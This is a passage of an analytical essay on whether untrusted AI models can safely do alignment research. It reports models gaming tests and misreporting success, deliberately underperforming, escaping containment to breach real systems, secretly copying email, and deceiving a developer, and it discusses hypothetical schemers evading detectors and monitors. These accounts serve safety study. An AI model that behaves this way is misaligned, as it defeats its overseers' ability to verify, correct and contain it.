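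Even a tight limit helps only if people can express the property they care about in terms of inputs and outputs. They can do this for "the output stays below 3" but not for "the model is not scheming".

### Proposals for provably safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Developers would write a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then check a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification.

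For an AI system that runs a chemical plant, the specification might require the pressure in a tank to stay below 10 bar, and the world model would describe how the pressure responds to heaters and valves. A proof could cover every sequence of actions the system might take. But if the world model assumed that a safety valve opens within two seconds, and the actual valve was corroded and took ten, the pressure could still rise above 10 bar.

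AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, which makes the proposal more practical. However, a better prover does not supply an accurate world model or a good specification. As Wentworth warned, a specification can take as much work as the program itself, and human values are even harder to specify. A rule against manipulating users, for example, would need a mathematical account of how people form beliefs and which ways of influencing them are acceptable.

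One reply is that developers can prove narrower properties without specifying all human values. For example, they can prove that the software confining a research agent never lets it open a network connection, or that a scoring program never reveals the test data. The world model then mainly describes a computer, which people designed and understand fairly well. The model may still omit hardware faults and careless staff.

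This reply is convincing for barriers around an AI system, and an untrusted model could write much of the proof. It is less convincing for the research the system produces, because a research agent affects the world mainly through what people read and believe. A proof that the agent cannot reach the internet would not show that its conclusions are honest.

### What a suspected model can be asked to prove

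People can accept a formal proof as valid even if they suspect the model that wrote it of scheming, which isn't true of most other research. Because Lean files can contain programs, people should run the proof on an isolated computer. They should also check it with up-to-date versions of more than one kernel. The bugs of July 2026 show that some risk remains, but anyone can repeat the check as kernels improve.

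Choosing the theorem needs much more caution than delegating its proof. People should write the statement and definitions themselves, or take them from a source the model did not influence, and test them on simple cases. They should also read the assumptions before using the theorem to support a claim about a real system. An untrusted model can suggest a statement, but it should not be the only judge of whether the statement captures what people want to know.

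An untrusted model should not choose the research questions alone either. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the problems in the October release, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. In alignment research, a list of failures would show where people might try again without the model. It would not show whether the model had deliberately underperformed, because the model could withhold a proof it had found, and a kernel can check only the proofs it receives.

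## Can open-ended theory and overall safety judgements be delegated?

Researchers cannot settle conceptual questions with proofs or experiments in time, but they still have to answer them when deciding which research to pursue and whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

### What the work consists of

A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. In one well-known threat model, a system schemes during training so that its developers release it. Researchers use threat models to choose their tests, so they don't test for routes to harm that nobody has thought of.

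Other theoretical work tries to define agency and goals. A thermostat switches on the heating when a room gets cold, but few people would say that it wants the room to be warm. The definition matters when researchers search a language model for hidden goals, because they have to decide what counts as one. If they look only for goals that the model writes down, they will miss a goal that shows up as a slight bias across thousands of decisions.

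Setting research strategy means dividing people, money and computing power between approaches. A laboratory that spends a year on interpretability cannot rerun that year with the same staff working on debate to compare the results. Advice from an AI system may also flatter the person who asks. Carlsmith imagines developers who ask for an overall plan to build advanced AI and get one that appeals to flaws in their thinking.

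The overall safety assessment draws on all the other research. Bowkis and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, given all the evidence. It might take the form of a formal argument, a risk report, one person's judgement or a survey of the laboratory's research staff. If the new model will do alignment research itself, the laboratory also has to estimate whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

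### Why agreement among experts is weak evidence

Agreement among physicists is usually strong evidence, because a physicist who disagreed could propose an experiment that might prove the others wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when people can only think and argue, because they may have read the same papers and picked up the same mistaken assumption, as physicists did with the luminiferous aether. If twenty employees of a laboratory all think a new model is safe, they have probably seen the same test results, so their agreement may be little more evidence than one employee's opinion.

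Alignment experts already disagree often. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who observed that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano and still could not tell who was right, even though Yudkowsky considered both of them honest. He expected people to do worse with AI systems that might be lying.

Experts disagree about which existing conceptual research is good, so it is hard even to say what expert-level work would be. Carlsmith also worries that some disagreements might persist after much more research, in which case some important decision-makers could remain wrong. The field is young, so its disagreements may narrow. Until they do, a laboratory could get the answer it wants by choosing which experts to ask.

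People can agree more easily on a single argument than on a conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 criticisms of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. They rated each criticism by hand for qualities such as correctness, clarity and how much it weakened the original text.

In a trial, four to six people rated 52 of the criticisms separately and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a combined measure of error, where 0 means perfect agreement. After discussion, the differences fell to 0.06–0.07. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one criticism even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

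Three large disagreements remained, including one over how convincing an appeal to intuition was. The raters were the researchers and two others, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have given different results. Even so, the trial suggests that people should ask experts whether a particular objection succeeds before asking them whether a model is safe.

### The undetected-errors argument

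Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ask what could go wrong even if none of the research agents is scheming. They focus on the case where people wrongly believe they have aligned the next model because the research contains serious mistakes that nobody has noticed. They set aside sabotage and cases where people and agents fail to align the model and know it.

The proposed approach uses a chain of models. People first establish that one agent is not scheming, and that agent then helps them align and assess a slightly more capable one. If the assessment is good enough, the new agent helps with the next model, and so on up to superintelligence. One overconfident assessment could therefore let a misaligned model work on all its successors.

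Each assessment has to be calibrated as well as favourable. Of the models that calibrated assessors give a 5% chance of scheming, about one in twenty will be schemers. Calibration is difficult because assessors have to judge what stand-in tests imply about a model's behaviour after release, and combine many results that may share the same weakness. Humans make systematic errors on both tasks, so mistakes will get through whether people or agents trained on human feedback do the work.

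Later research may expose such mistakes only after the laboratory has released a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, compares alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. Developers who want a model to write better code can let it try and see whether the code works, but they cannot safely learn whether a powerful model would seize control by giving it the chance. Alignment research may therefore lack tasks whose outcomes give safe feedback, which may make it slower to automate than capabilities research.

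Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, so the argument against delegation also depends on agents' mistakes being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that they will be.

Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues think many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

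Reviewers may also fail to look for mistakes that a person would not make, like the revealing file name.

A third reason is that copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistakes because they share weights and training data, whereas human researchers have at least had different teachers.

Agents can also produce far more research than people can. An assessment that draws on thousands of papers may contain shared assumptions that nobody can trace, and reviewers may feel pressure to read too quickly.

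Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. People might then be unable to find mistakes in the method.

Of the five reasons, those about shared training and volume seem the strongest, because they apply to any laboratory that runs many copies of one model. Reviewers can learn to look for strange mistakes once they have seen a few, and arguments that nobody can follow are mostly a problem for the future. None of the five reasons depends on an agent having a hidden objective, so a laboratory that proved its agents had none would still need another reason to trust their safety assessment.

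### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose agents write ten papers about whether a new model is scheming, and all ten are favourable. Each paper had an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the results are independent, the chance of ten favourable papers is higher for a safe model by a factor of

(0.8 ÷ 0.4)^10 = 1,024

Someone who began with even odds would now put the chance of scheming at 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

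Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and that this theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests cannot tell a scheming model from a safe one, so a scheming model also has an 80% chance of a favourable result in each paper. The probability of ten favourable papers is then

- for a safe model: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107
- for a scheming model: 0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.011

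Starting from even odds, the chance of scheming is 0.011 ÷ (0.011 + 0.107), or about 9%. This is more than ninety times the first answer, even though every paper may have reported its experiment correctly.

More papers that rely on the same theory would hardly help. Ninety more favourable ones would leave the chance of scheming at about 9%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is false. One favourable paper that did not depend on the theory would cut the chance of scheming to about 5%. If researchers tested the theory and reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%.

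Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. When prices fell, many mortgages that had looked like separate risks defaulted at once.

Some shared weaknesses are easy to see, such as two papers' reliance on the same interpretability tool. Others are harder to find because they involve three or more results. If someone flips two coins, knowing how the first landed doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing how both landed makes the answer certain. Similarly, any two of three papers might look independent even though the three together are not.

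The connections can also change. Many papers might assume that a model cannot influence its own training. If a new model learned to do so, those papers could all become unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a technique from safety engineering that maps how confidence in one claim depends on others. This would help with known connections, but people would still have to identify the rest.

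### Replies to the argument

One reader of the paper replied that people already discount work from sources they trust less. If they know that AI research contains hidden mistakes, it will change their minds less. Millions of AI papers might then persuade people only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, undetected errors mainly reduce productivity, and false confidence is a smaller danger.

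This describes careful people well, but discounting each paper separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose cautious readers treat each favourable paper as only 1.5 times as likely to be produced by a safe model as by a scheming one, instead of twice as likely. Ten papers still bring the chance of scheming down to 1.7%, far below the correct 9%. With a hundred papers, even a factor of 1.1 would bring it below 0.01%. Readers need to limit how much the whole collection can change their estimate, and setting that limit requires judging how likely a shared mistake is.

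Another reader, who tests physical machines controlled by AI, argued that people can supervise more of the assessment than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests cover, and keep searching for missing ones. When they find a new kind of failure, they can add an ordinary check for it. This approach reduces the problem but does not show how to combine correlated results. The reader also acknowledged that it works less well if a model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result.

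Carlsmith offers a more general reason for hope, which is that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix cheating and flattery because these problems also hinder the use of AI in medicine, business planning and capabilities research. However, a solution may arrive too late for alignment, and mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment. Companies would also gain most from solutions for work they can eventually check, for example by seeing whether a business plan made money.

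### Can skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must be trained to be reliable on hard-to-supervise tasks, and that human feedback alone cannot achieve this. One alternative is to train agents on related tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill generalising to the hard-to-supervise ones. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of alignment experiments might also become good at predicting whether a model will scheme after release.

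People may train an agent on one task because they cannot grade its work on another. It is then difficult to find out whether the skill has carried over, since the normal test would be to grade the agent on the second task. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way of grading the second task.

People make reliable predictions about situations they have never observed. Carlsmith gives the example of knowing someone called Jill well enough to be confident that she will not murder you next Tuesday. But people who trust Jill also have a lifetime of experience with other humans. They have much less experience with AI systems, and none with systems more capable than themselves.

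Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains why alignment depends on such predictions. A model has to keep behaving well when it moves from situations where misbehaviour is harmless to the first one where it is dangerous. People may also have to apply their concepts and values to a world that AI has greatly changed. They cannot always do this by following past practice, because reflection sometimes leads them to revise it, for example when someone decides that eating meat is wrong.

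The evidence that skill in mathematics and programming carries over to conceptual questions is mixed at best. Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that developers train mainly on problems with checkable answers. Thinking slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.1's errors in ranking criticisms and slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's, but the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that training on mathematics and code does not generalise to philosophical argument. Newer models may have improved in this respect.

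### Can people improve the grading instead?

The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which people could train agents on the judgements they reach through debate or decomposition. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition could help as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often this holds in alignment research.

Combining the answers is harder. The conclusion of a mathematical argument is true if the premises are true and every step is valid. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the same ten probabilities can support very different conclusions, as in the ten-paper example. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods do not deal with this problem satisfactorily.

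Researchers can study possible solutions on questions whose answers are already known. They might test whether a form of oversight helps non-experts reach the same answer as specialists. They might also use research completed after a model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing directly whether agents can combine evidence about events that depend on one another. They also propose exercises in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them.

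All these tests use questions with known answers, so people would again have to assume that a method also works on questions whose answers are unknown. Making that assumption is still safer than trusting an agent because its work looks good.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith argues that people should automate empirical alignment research first and use it to judge conceptual work better. Agents could run many experiments on oversight methods, interpretability, generalisation and the detection of scheming. People could check much of this research with further experiments, and the results would help them decide when to trust an agent's theoretical arguments.

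Agents could invent new forms of oversight as well as test existing ones. Debate was a conceptual proposal in 2018 because models were too weak for a realistic trial. If someone proposed a similar method now, researchers could try it immediately, so Carlsmith would count the proposal as empirical research.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP, a system that safely matches the best human alignment researchers, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He thinks the main requirement is much more of the experimental work researchers already do. Someone will have to combine the results into an accurate risk assessment, which is partly conceptual work, but engineers also do this for aircraft and nuclear power stations. He expects conceptual research to matter more on the way to superintelligence.

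If he is wrong about the alignment MVP, the plan could become circular, because people would need AI help with difficult theory to build the first AI they could trust to help with it.

Some researchers think conceptual work is the core of the alignment problem. They argue that people must understand a superintelligence extremely well, because any part they do not understand could kill them. This would require deep theories of minds, values and intelligence. A related view is that a bad metric can be worse than none, because researchers who optimize for it may stop trying to understand the problem.

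Carlsmith agrees that aligning a superintelligence will probably take deep understanding, though he thinks AI systems could be the ones who have it. He doubts that most of this understanding has to come from untestable theory, and asks how much untestable research people needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors.

The comparison with rocket engineering supports Carlsmith's view of how people come to understand a new technology. It is less reassuring about the final safety judgement, because rocket engineers could watch a rocket explode on the test stand and build another. Carlsmith replies that people could study an alignment MVP more safely than a superintelligence, because it would be much weaker and might have no way to take over. His plan therefore works best if laboratories automate empirical research early, while failures are still small enough to learn from.

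He also thinks conceptual work may have an advantage because it does not have to wait for experiments to finish. In 2025, he already found models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

### How well do models reason about conceptual questions?

Cooper and colleagues give an example of a mistake by Claude Opus 4. Philosophers have long debated whether a statement about what ought to happen can follow from statements about what is the case. One text in the dataset claims to show that it can:

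1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection was that the first statement already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the statement only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. The real problem is that the second statement implies a moral claim, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude gave it 0.9.

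GPT-5 was the best of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025. In the trial with 52 criticisms, its ratings differed from the experts' final average by 0.17, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the experts' first ratings. Models might also have gained some accuracy by recognising writing styles, because model-written criticisms were disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones were almost always strong.

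*ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of argument skills, also found that judging the quality of arguments was harder for language models than any other skill it covered, such as finding arguments in a text or writing new ones.

Models have since improved. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined three tests into a score from 0 to 100. An expanded version of the argument-rating test counts for 60% of the score. This test measures the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Because experts disagree somewhat, even an ideal model would probably score about 85 on it.

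The other two tests count for 20% each. One has multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including how a system should act when it may be dealing with copies of itself. The other checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should not give a higher probability to a laboratory delaying a release and retraining the model than to the laboratory delaying the release at all.

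In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, which leaves little room for that test to measure further progress. Overall scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to approach the ceiling of the argument-rating test within about a year.

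A model that reached the ceiling would be very useful for sorting good arguments from bad ones, but it might share the experts' blind spots. The index does not yet measure how well a model comes up with its own arguments. Consistency is also a limited guide, because a model that gives a 1% chance of scheming and a 99% chance of no scheming is perfectly consistent whether or not it is right.

The argument-rating test also spares the model from having to find an objection, because someone has already picked one out. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models, and found that these tests mostly measure agreement with human judgements on carefully prepared cases. Such cases usually make clear which facts matter, whereas in a safety assessment someone has to notice the important fact among thousands of experimental results.

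None of these tests measures whether a model is honest. A scheming model that reasons well would probably do well on them, and it would be better at constructing a misleading argument than one that reasons badly.

### What an untrusted model can still contribute

An untrusted model can offer objections and counterexamples that people can verify. Suppose researchers define deception as saying something the speaker believes is false. The model might point out that a salesman can deceive a customer using only true statements, by mentioning a car's new tyres but not its faulty brakes. The researchers can see that their definition misses this case without having to trust the model.

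An agent can also look for assumptions that several papers share. If it reports that eight of the ten favourable papers depend on the same theory, people can read those eight to check whether they do. They can then repeat the calculation with different estimates of how likely the theory is to be false. Agents can likewise suggest new threat models for people to add to their own list.

Checking objections still takes time. Cooper and colleagues' experts spent about 5 to 15 minutes on each short text and criticism. At that rate, one person would need between 83 and 250 hours to check a thousand objections. People could use another model to discard the weakest ones, but they would need to read a sample of what it discarded.

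A scheming agent could also mislead people using only correct objections. It might list thirty real problems with the oversight method most likely to expose it, and only two with a method it could evade. People should therefore ask for objections to every option they are considering, and also ask other models and human critics. If an agent finds no objection to a safety assessment, that should not make anyone more confident in the assessment.

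People should make the final judgement, even though their judgement is flawed too. They should decide what evidence the assessment needs before agents start producing it, and write down their own estimate of the risk before reading an agent's. If the agent's estimate is much lower, they should look for a specific piece of evidence that explains the difference and check it themselves before lowering their own estimate.

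## When does suspected misalignment rule delegation out?

People can use an untrusted model without first deciding whether it is misaligned, but what they know about it affects which checks they can rely on. They may have no evidence either way, may have caught the model being careless or cheating, or may have evidence that it is scheming.

### Grades of suspicion

If people have no evidence that a model is misaligned, checks of its output and checks of its process both count as evidence about its work. Careful work on tasks they have verified is a reason to expect careful work on similar tasks. In a low-stakes setting, they can examine a sample of the work and accept the rest.

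Once researchers have caught a model cheating, they cannot rely on its own account of what it did. They need reruns, held-out tests and logs written by the computer system. Evidence about the model is still useful, because a model that pursues high scores will usually cheat in a test that rewards cheating. Researchers can measure how often it cheats there and expect a similar rate in similar work.

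Some tests offer a model extra reward for cheating. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a saboteur could give up that reward to keep its willingness to cheat hidden. Evidence of scheming therefore weakens process checks first, because good behaviour is no longer a reason to trust the model.

Suppose people think a model is 60% likely to be honest, 30% likely to be careless and 10% likely to be scheming. An honest model passes each behavioural test 95% of the time and a careless one 50%. A schemer imitates the honest model, so it also passes 95% of the time. If the model passes ten tests in a row, the chance that it is careless falls below 0.1%, but the chance that it is scheming rises from 10% to about 14%. It rises because the tests almost eliminate carelessness but cannot distinguish a schemer from an honest model.

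A failed test still counts against a model, since a schemer would seldom have a reason to look worse than it is. But a clean record can no longer make up for a weak output check, and that check has to be stronger than usual. Carlsmith compares this to a manager reviewing an employee's work. The manager needs different standards for an employee who may be trying to ruin the company than for one who may make mistakes or try to get a good review. Sabotage may also stay hidden long after the task is over. Scientists have a good record of evaluating each other's research, but they have rarely had to do so while many colleagues were trying to deceive them. Song's experiment showed that reviewers miss many deliberately planted flaws.

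### Evidence on current models

Much of the public evidence on current models points to carelessness and cheating. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

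The cheating also misled other models. Greenblatt had several agents work separately on a numerically scored task, then asked another model to merge their approaches. One approach owed its high score to blatant cheating. The merging model disclosed this immediately when he asked, but not before, and he had already spent time refining the combined method. Reviewer models occasionally passed cheating even after he had told them to look for that specific kind.

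This is mostly one person's experience, and Greenblatt says he uses models in ways that probably make the problem worse. He expects less of it in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. But he found the most trouble on tasks that are large, hard and difficult to check with a program, and much of alignment research resembles those tasks.

Anthropic's own figures show that the problem persists. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, yet Greenblatt notes that it cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. Bowkis and colleagues give a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the two rates are comparable only if the tasks and instructions were the same.

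Greenblatt guesses that training has given the models a general tendency to appear successful, made up of many habits rather than one coherent goal. He does not think they are deliberately sabotaging anything. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the specific problems he describes will shrink greatly within a year, but he expects similar ones to persist on work that is very hard to check.

Cheating is still a reason to watch for scheming. Greenblatt explains that training may reward cheating, while developers choose the training methods that produce the best-behaved models in use. Together, these pressures favour models that cheat in training and hide it afterwards. Schemers fit that description, but so do other kinds of model.

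Some behaviour is harder to classify. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but is not sure. Secrecy like this calls for an investigation, but one case with a plausible innocent cause does not establish that the agent has a hidden long-term objective.

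### Three ways to delegate despite possible scheming

Carlsmith describes three routes to safe automated alignment research, which laboratories can combine.

One option is to use models that do not scheme. Carlsmith thinks the first models able to do expert-level alignment research may not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and developers train them much as they train current models. Scheming also requires a model that understands its own situation, makes plans and has long-term goals. A model that runs one interpretability experiment may not need all of these, even though the field as a whole has a long-term aim. Some people reply that any AI capable of serious science would begin to reflect on what it really wants and turn against its developers. Carlsmith does not settle the question, but observes that this view implies strong predictions about which kinds of science non-scheming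 models will be unable to do.

Another route is to detect scheming and prevent it. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant imagines a model that plans to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. Researchers might be able to detect that thought, but another participant asks what they would do next. If they retrained the model until the detector stopped flagging it, they might teach it to hide the thought. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk but distinguishes between training a model against a detector and using the detector only to check the result. Using it only as a check puts much less pressure on the model to evade detection, although developers still apply some if they keep trying new training methods until a model passes.

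The third route is to use models that may be scheming, but only for work that people can check robustly. Carlsmith sets three conditions:

- People can establish that the work is as good as a top human expert's and free of sabotage.
- They can get the model to do its best instead of sandbagging.
- They can prevent it from doing serious harm in other ways, such as copying itself elsewhere or manipulating people.

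Carlsmith says getting research from active schemers should scare people. If a laboratory seems likely to do this, he thinks it should first look for another plan, such as holding back more capable systems. If it goes ahead, he thinks the arrangement should be temporary and aim to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later models.

### The case for keeping a suspected model away

Some people think that a model suspected of misalignment should do no alignment research, and they mock the plan as getting AI to "do our alignment homework". In a note to his essay, Carlsmith replies that hardly anyone complains about AI doing our cancer research homework. This answers the charge that the plan is lazy, but he also recognises the more serious objection that people may need to make much more progress on alignment themselves before AI help is safe enough to use.

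One reason is that alignment research may require a model to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would help it act against people. A model that designs monitoring also learns how people hope to catch it. Another reason comes from a reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, who argues that developers can recover from failures in capabilities research but may not get a second chance with alignment.

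Carlsmith replies that frontier models have already seen these dangerous topics in training. Keeping models away from them would require very different training, so he thinks the extra risk from using the models in alignment research is worth taking. His reply is convincing for general knowledge such as game theory, but less so for the details of a laboratory's current monitoring, which are not on the internet and which a model suspected of misalignment does not need to know.

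The argument about second chances is strong when developers will use a result to decide whether to release a powerful model. It is much weaker for a formal proof or a small experiment that others will repeat, because people can discard a bad result. Refusing all help also has a downside. Anthropic warns that if the models able to do this research are inclined to sabotage it, developers will at best face "enormous opportunity costs" because they cannot trust their best tools, and at worst will trust the models and fail to notice or undo the damage.

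### Can a model hide its ability on checkable tasks?

Output checks can reject bad research but cannot force a model to produce good research. Carlsmith has proposed that this may matter less than it seems for checkable work. His "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis is that if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then with rare exceptions people can use existing training techniques to get the model to do it.

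He borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose a blue banana can appear on a computer's screen only if someone has hacked the computer. People who can't hack it themselves can still see whether the banana appears. If a model has the ability to hack it but tends not to use it, they can reward the model whenever the banana appears, and training will strengthen whatever behavior made it appear. Training only has to bring out an ability the model already has.

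Training by reward needs at least one success to reward. If a reluctant model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, then 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including a success that training can build on. This fails if the model avoids every action that might succeed. People who know how to do the task themselves can still train the model on correct demonstrations. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes a weaker and safer hypothesis about tasks that people can already perform.

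For other tasks, a model might cooperate because it does not know whether people have a solution. If it sandbags (fails on purpose) and they do have one, they can retrain it on that solution, possibly changing the goals it was trying to protect. Carlsmith points out that the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of training, prevents sandbagging in such a case. This protection would weaken if models could coordinate or learn which solutions people lack. A model might also influence its own training, in which case even training on demonstrations could fail.

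Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis was true, and later experiments support it only in part. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes training on a small number of correct demonstrations as a strong way to recover hidden ability. But researchers usually study this in models they have instructed to underperform or trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. A model that had developed its own reasons to sandbag might resist the training more.

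*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) identifies several limits of training models not to sandbag. Training a reasoning model on another model's demonstrations may disrupt the way it works. Rewarding good answers avoids this problem, but only if people can judge the answers reliably. People might instead train the model to try hard on tasks they can check and hope that it also tries hard on others, but this can fail when a model sandbags on only some tasks. A model might also perform well throughout training to avoid changes to its goals, then sandbag again afterward.

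The hypothesis is harder to use for research tasks. Training needs many attempts, and one attempt at a research project can take days. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for their agents, 5,000 attempts of 48 hours each would cost $960,000, excluding the experiments. People also cannot recognise a full effort when they do not know what results are possible.

Sandbagging does the least harm when people use the model's work without treating its failures as evidence that a technique does not work or that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

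### Harm done while the work is under way

Carlsmith's condition about preventing other harm would matter even if every result could be checked perfectly. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that in 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation that ended with a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems or websites.

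The causes differed. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three companies blamed test environments wrongly left connected to the internet. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to succeed at their assigned task, so a model can do this kind of harm without a hidden objective.

Later disclosures were not limited to security breaches. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found it very difficult to make the model change course, even after telling it that the people involved were real. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not been given a cybersecurity task, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about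 an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam.

In an October experiment closer to alignment research, Trajectory Labs tested what agents do when a task is impossible. It asked them for official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then tried to get confidential information from the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

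A perfect output check would not have prevented this. If the agents had faced a real problem and returned a valid formal proof stolen from a private server, a proof assistant would have accepted it.

### How much trust, and for which tasks?

Redwood Research describes a range from relying entirely on control measures to full deference, in which people trust the model with everything. In between, control measures might stop crude misbehaviour but not the most skilful, or people might let a model make decisions in some fields while doing the work themselves in others.

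To defer to a model safely, Redwood Research requires that it not be scheming and that it be competent and well-motivated on open-ended work that nobody can check. Greenblatt found current models weakest on this kind of work. A model's known carelessness can therefore rule out full deference while still allowing people to delegate work that they verify.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a mathematical reason for deciding task by task. In their model, delegation depends on the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its values (how closely they match those of the person delegating) and its reach (which options it can use). If the agent shares the person's values and options, she should let it decide everything only if she has "total trust" in its beliefs:

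E_person[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

This means that, for any quantity X and threshold t, she must expect X to be at least t whenever she learns that the agent does. If the agent may have different values, she must also agree with its ranking of the options once she learns its beliefs and values. Few people could meet these conditions with any adviser, but delegating one kind of task requires much less.

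In one of their examples, Alice can open only the first three of five boxes, while her agent, Bob, can open all five. Each payoff in a box is equally likely, and an unopened box pays nothing.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Alice and Bob |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Alice and Bob |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
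| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Alice and Bob both leave box 3 closed. If each of them is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice earns an average of (2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67 on her own, and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) ÷ 5 = 1.9 through Bob. If Bob's interests differ from hers and he takes a fee of 1 each time, she still gets 0.9, so she should delegate. Greater accuracy can also make delegation worthwhile. An agent who could reach only Alice's three boxes, but could see inside them before deciding, would earn her an average of 3.22.

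Delegation can also be a mistake if Bob can reach a harmful enough option, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a sixth box loses Alice 1,000 when opened, and Bob has a 1% chance of opening it if he faces it. Without a fee, her average becomes (9.5 − 10) ÷ 6, or about −0.08, and she would do better alone. Delegating is better only if the chance that Bob opens the box is below about 0.55%. Containment matters because it prevents Bob from reaching that box.

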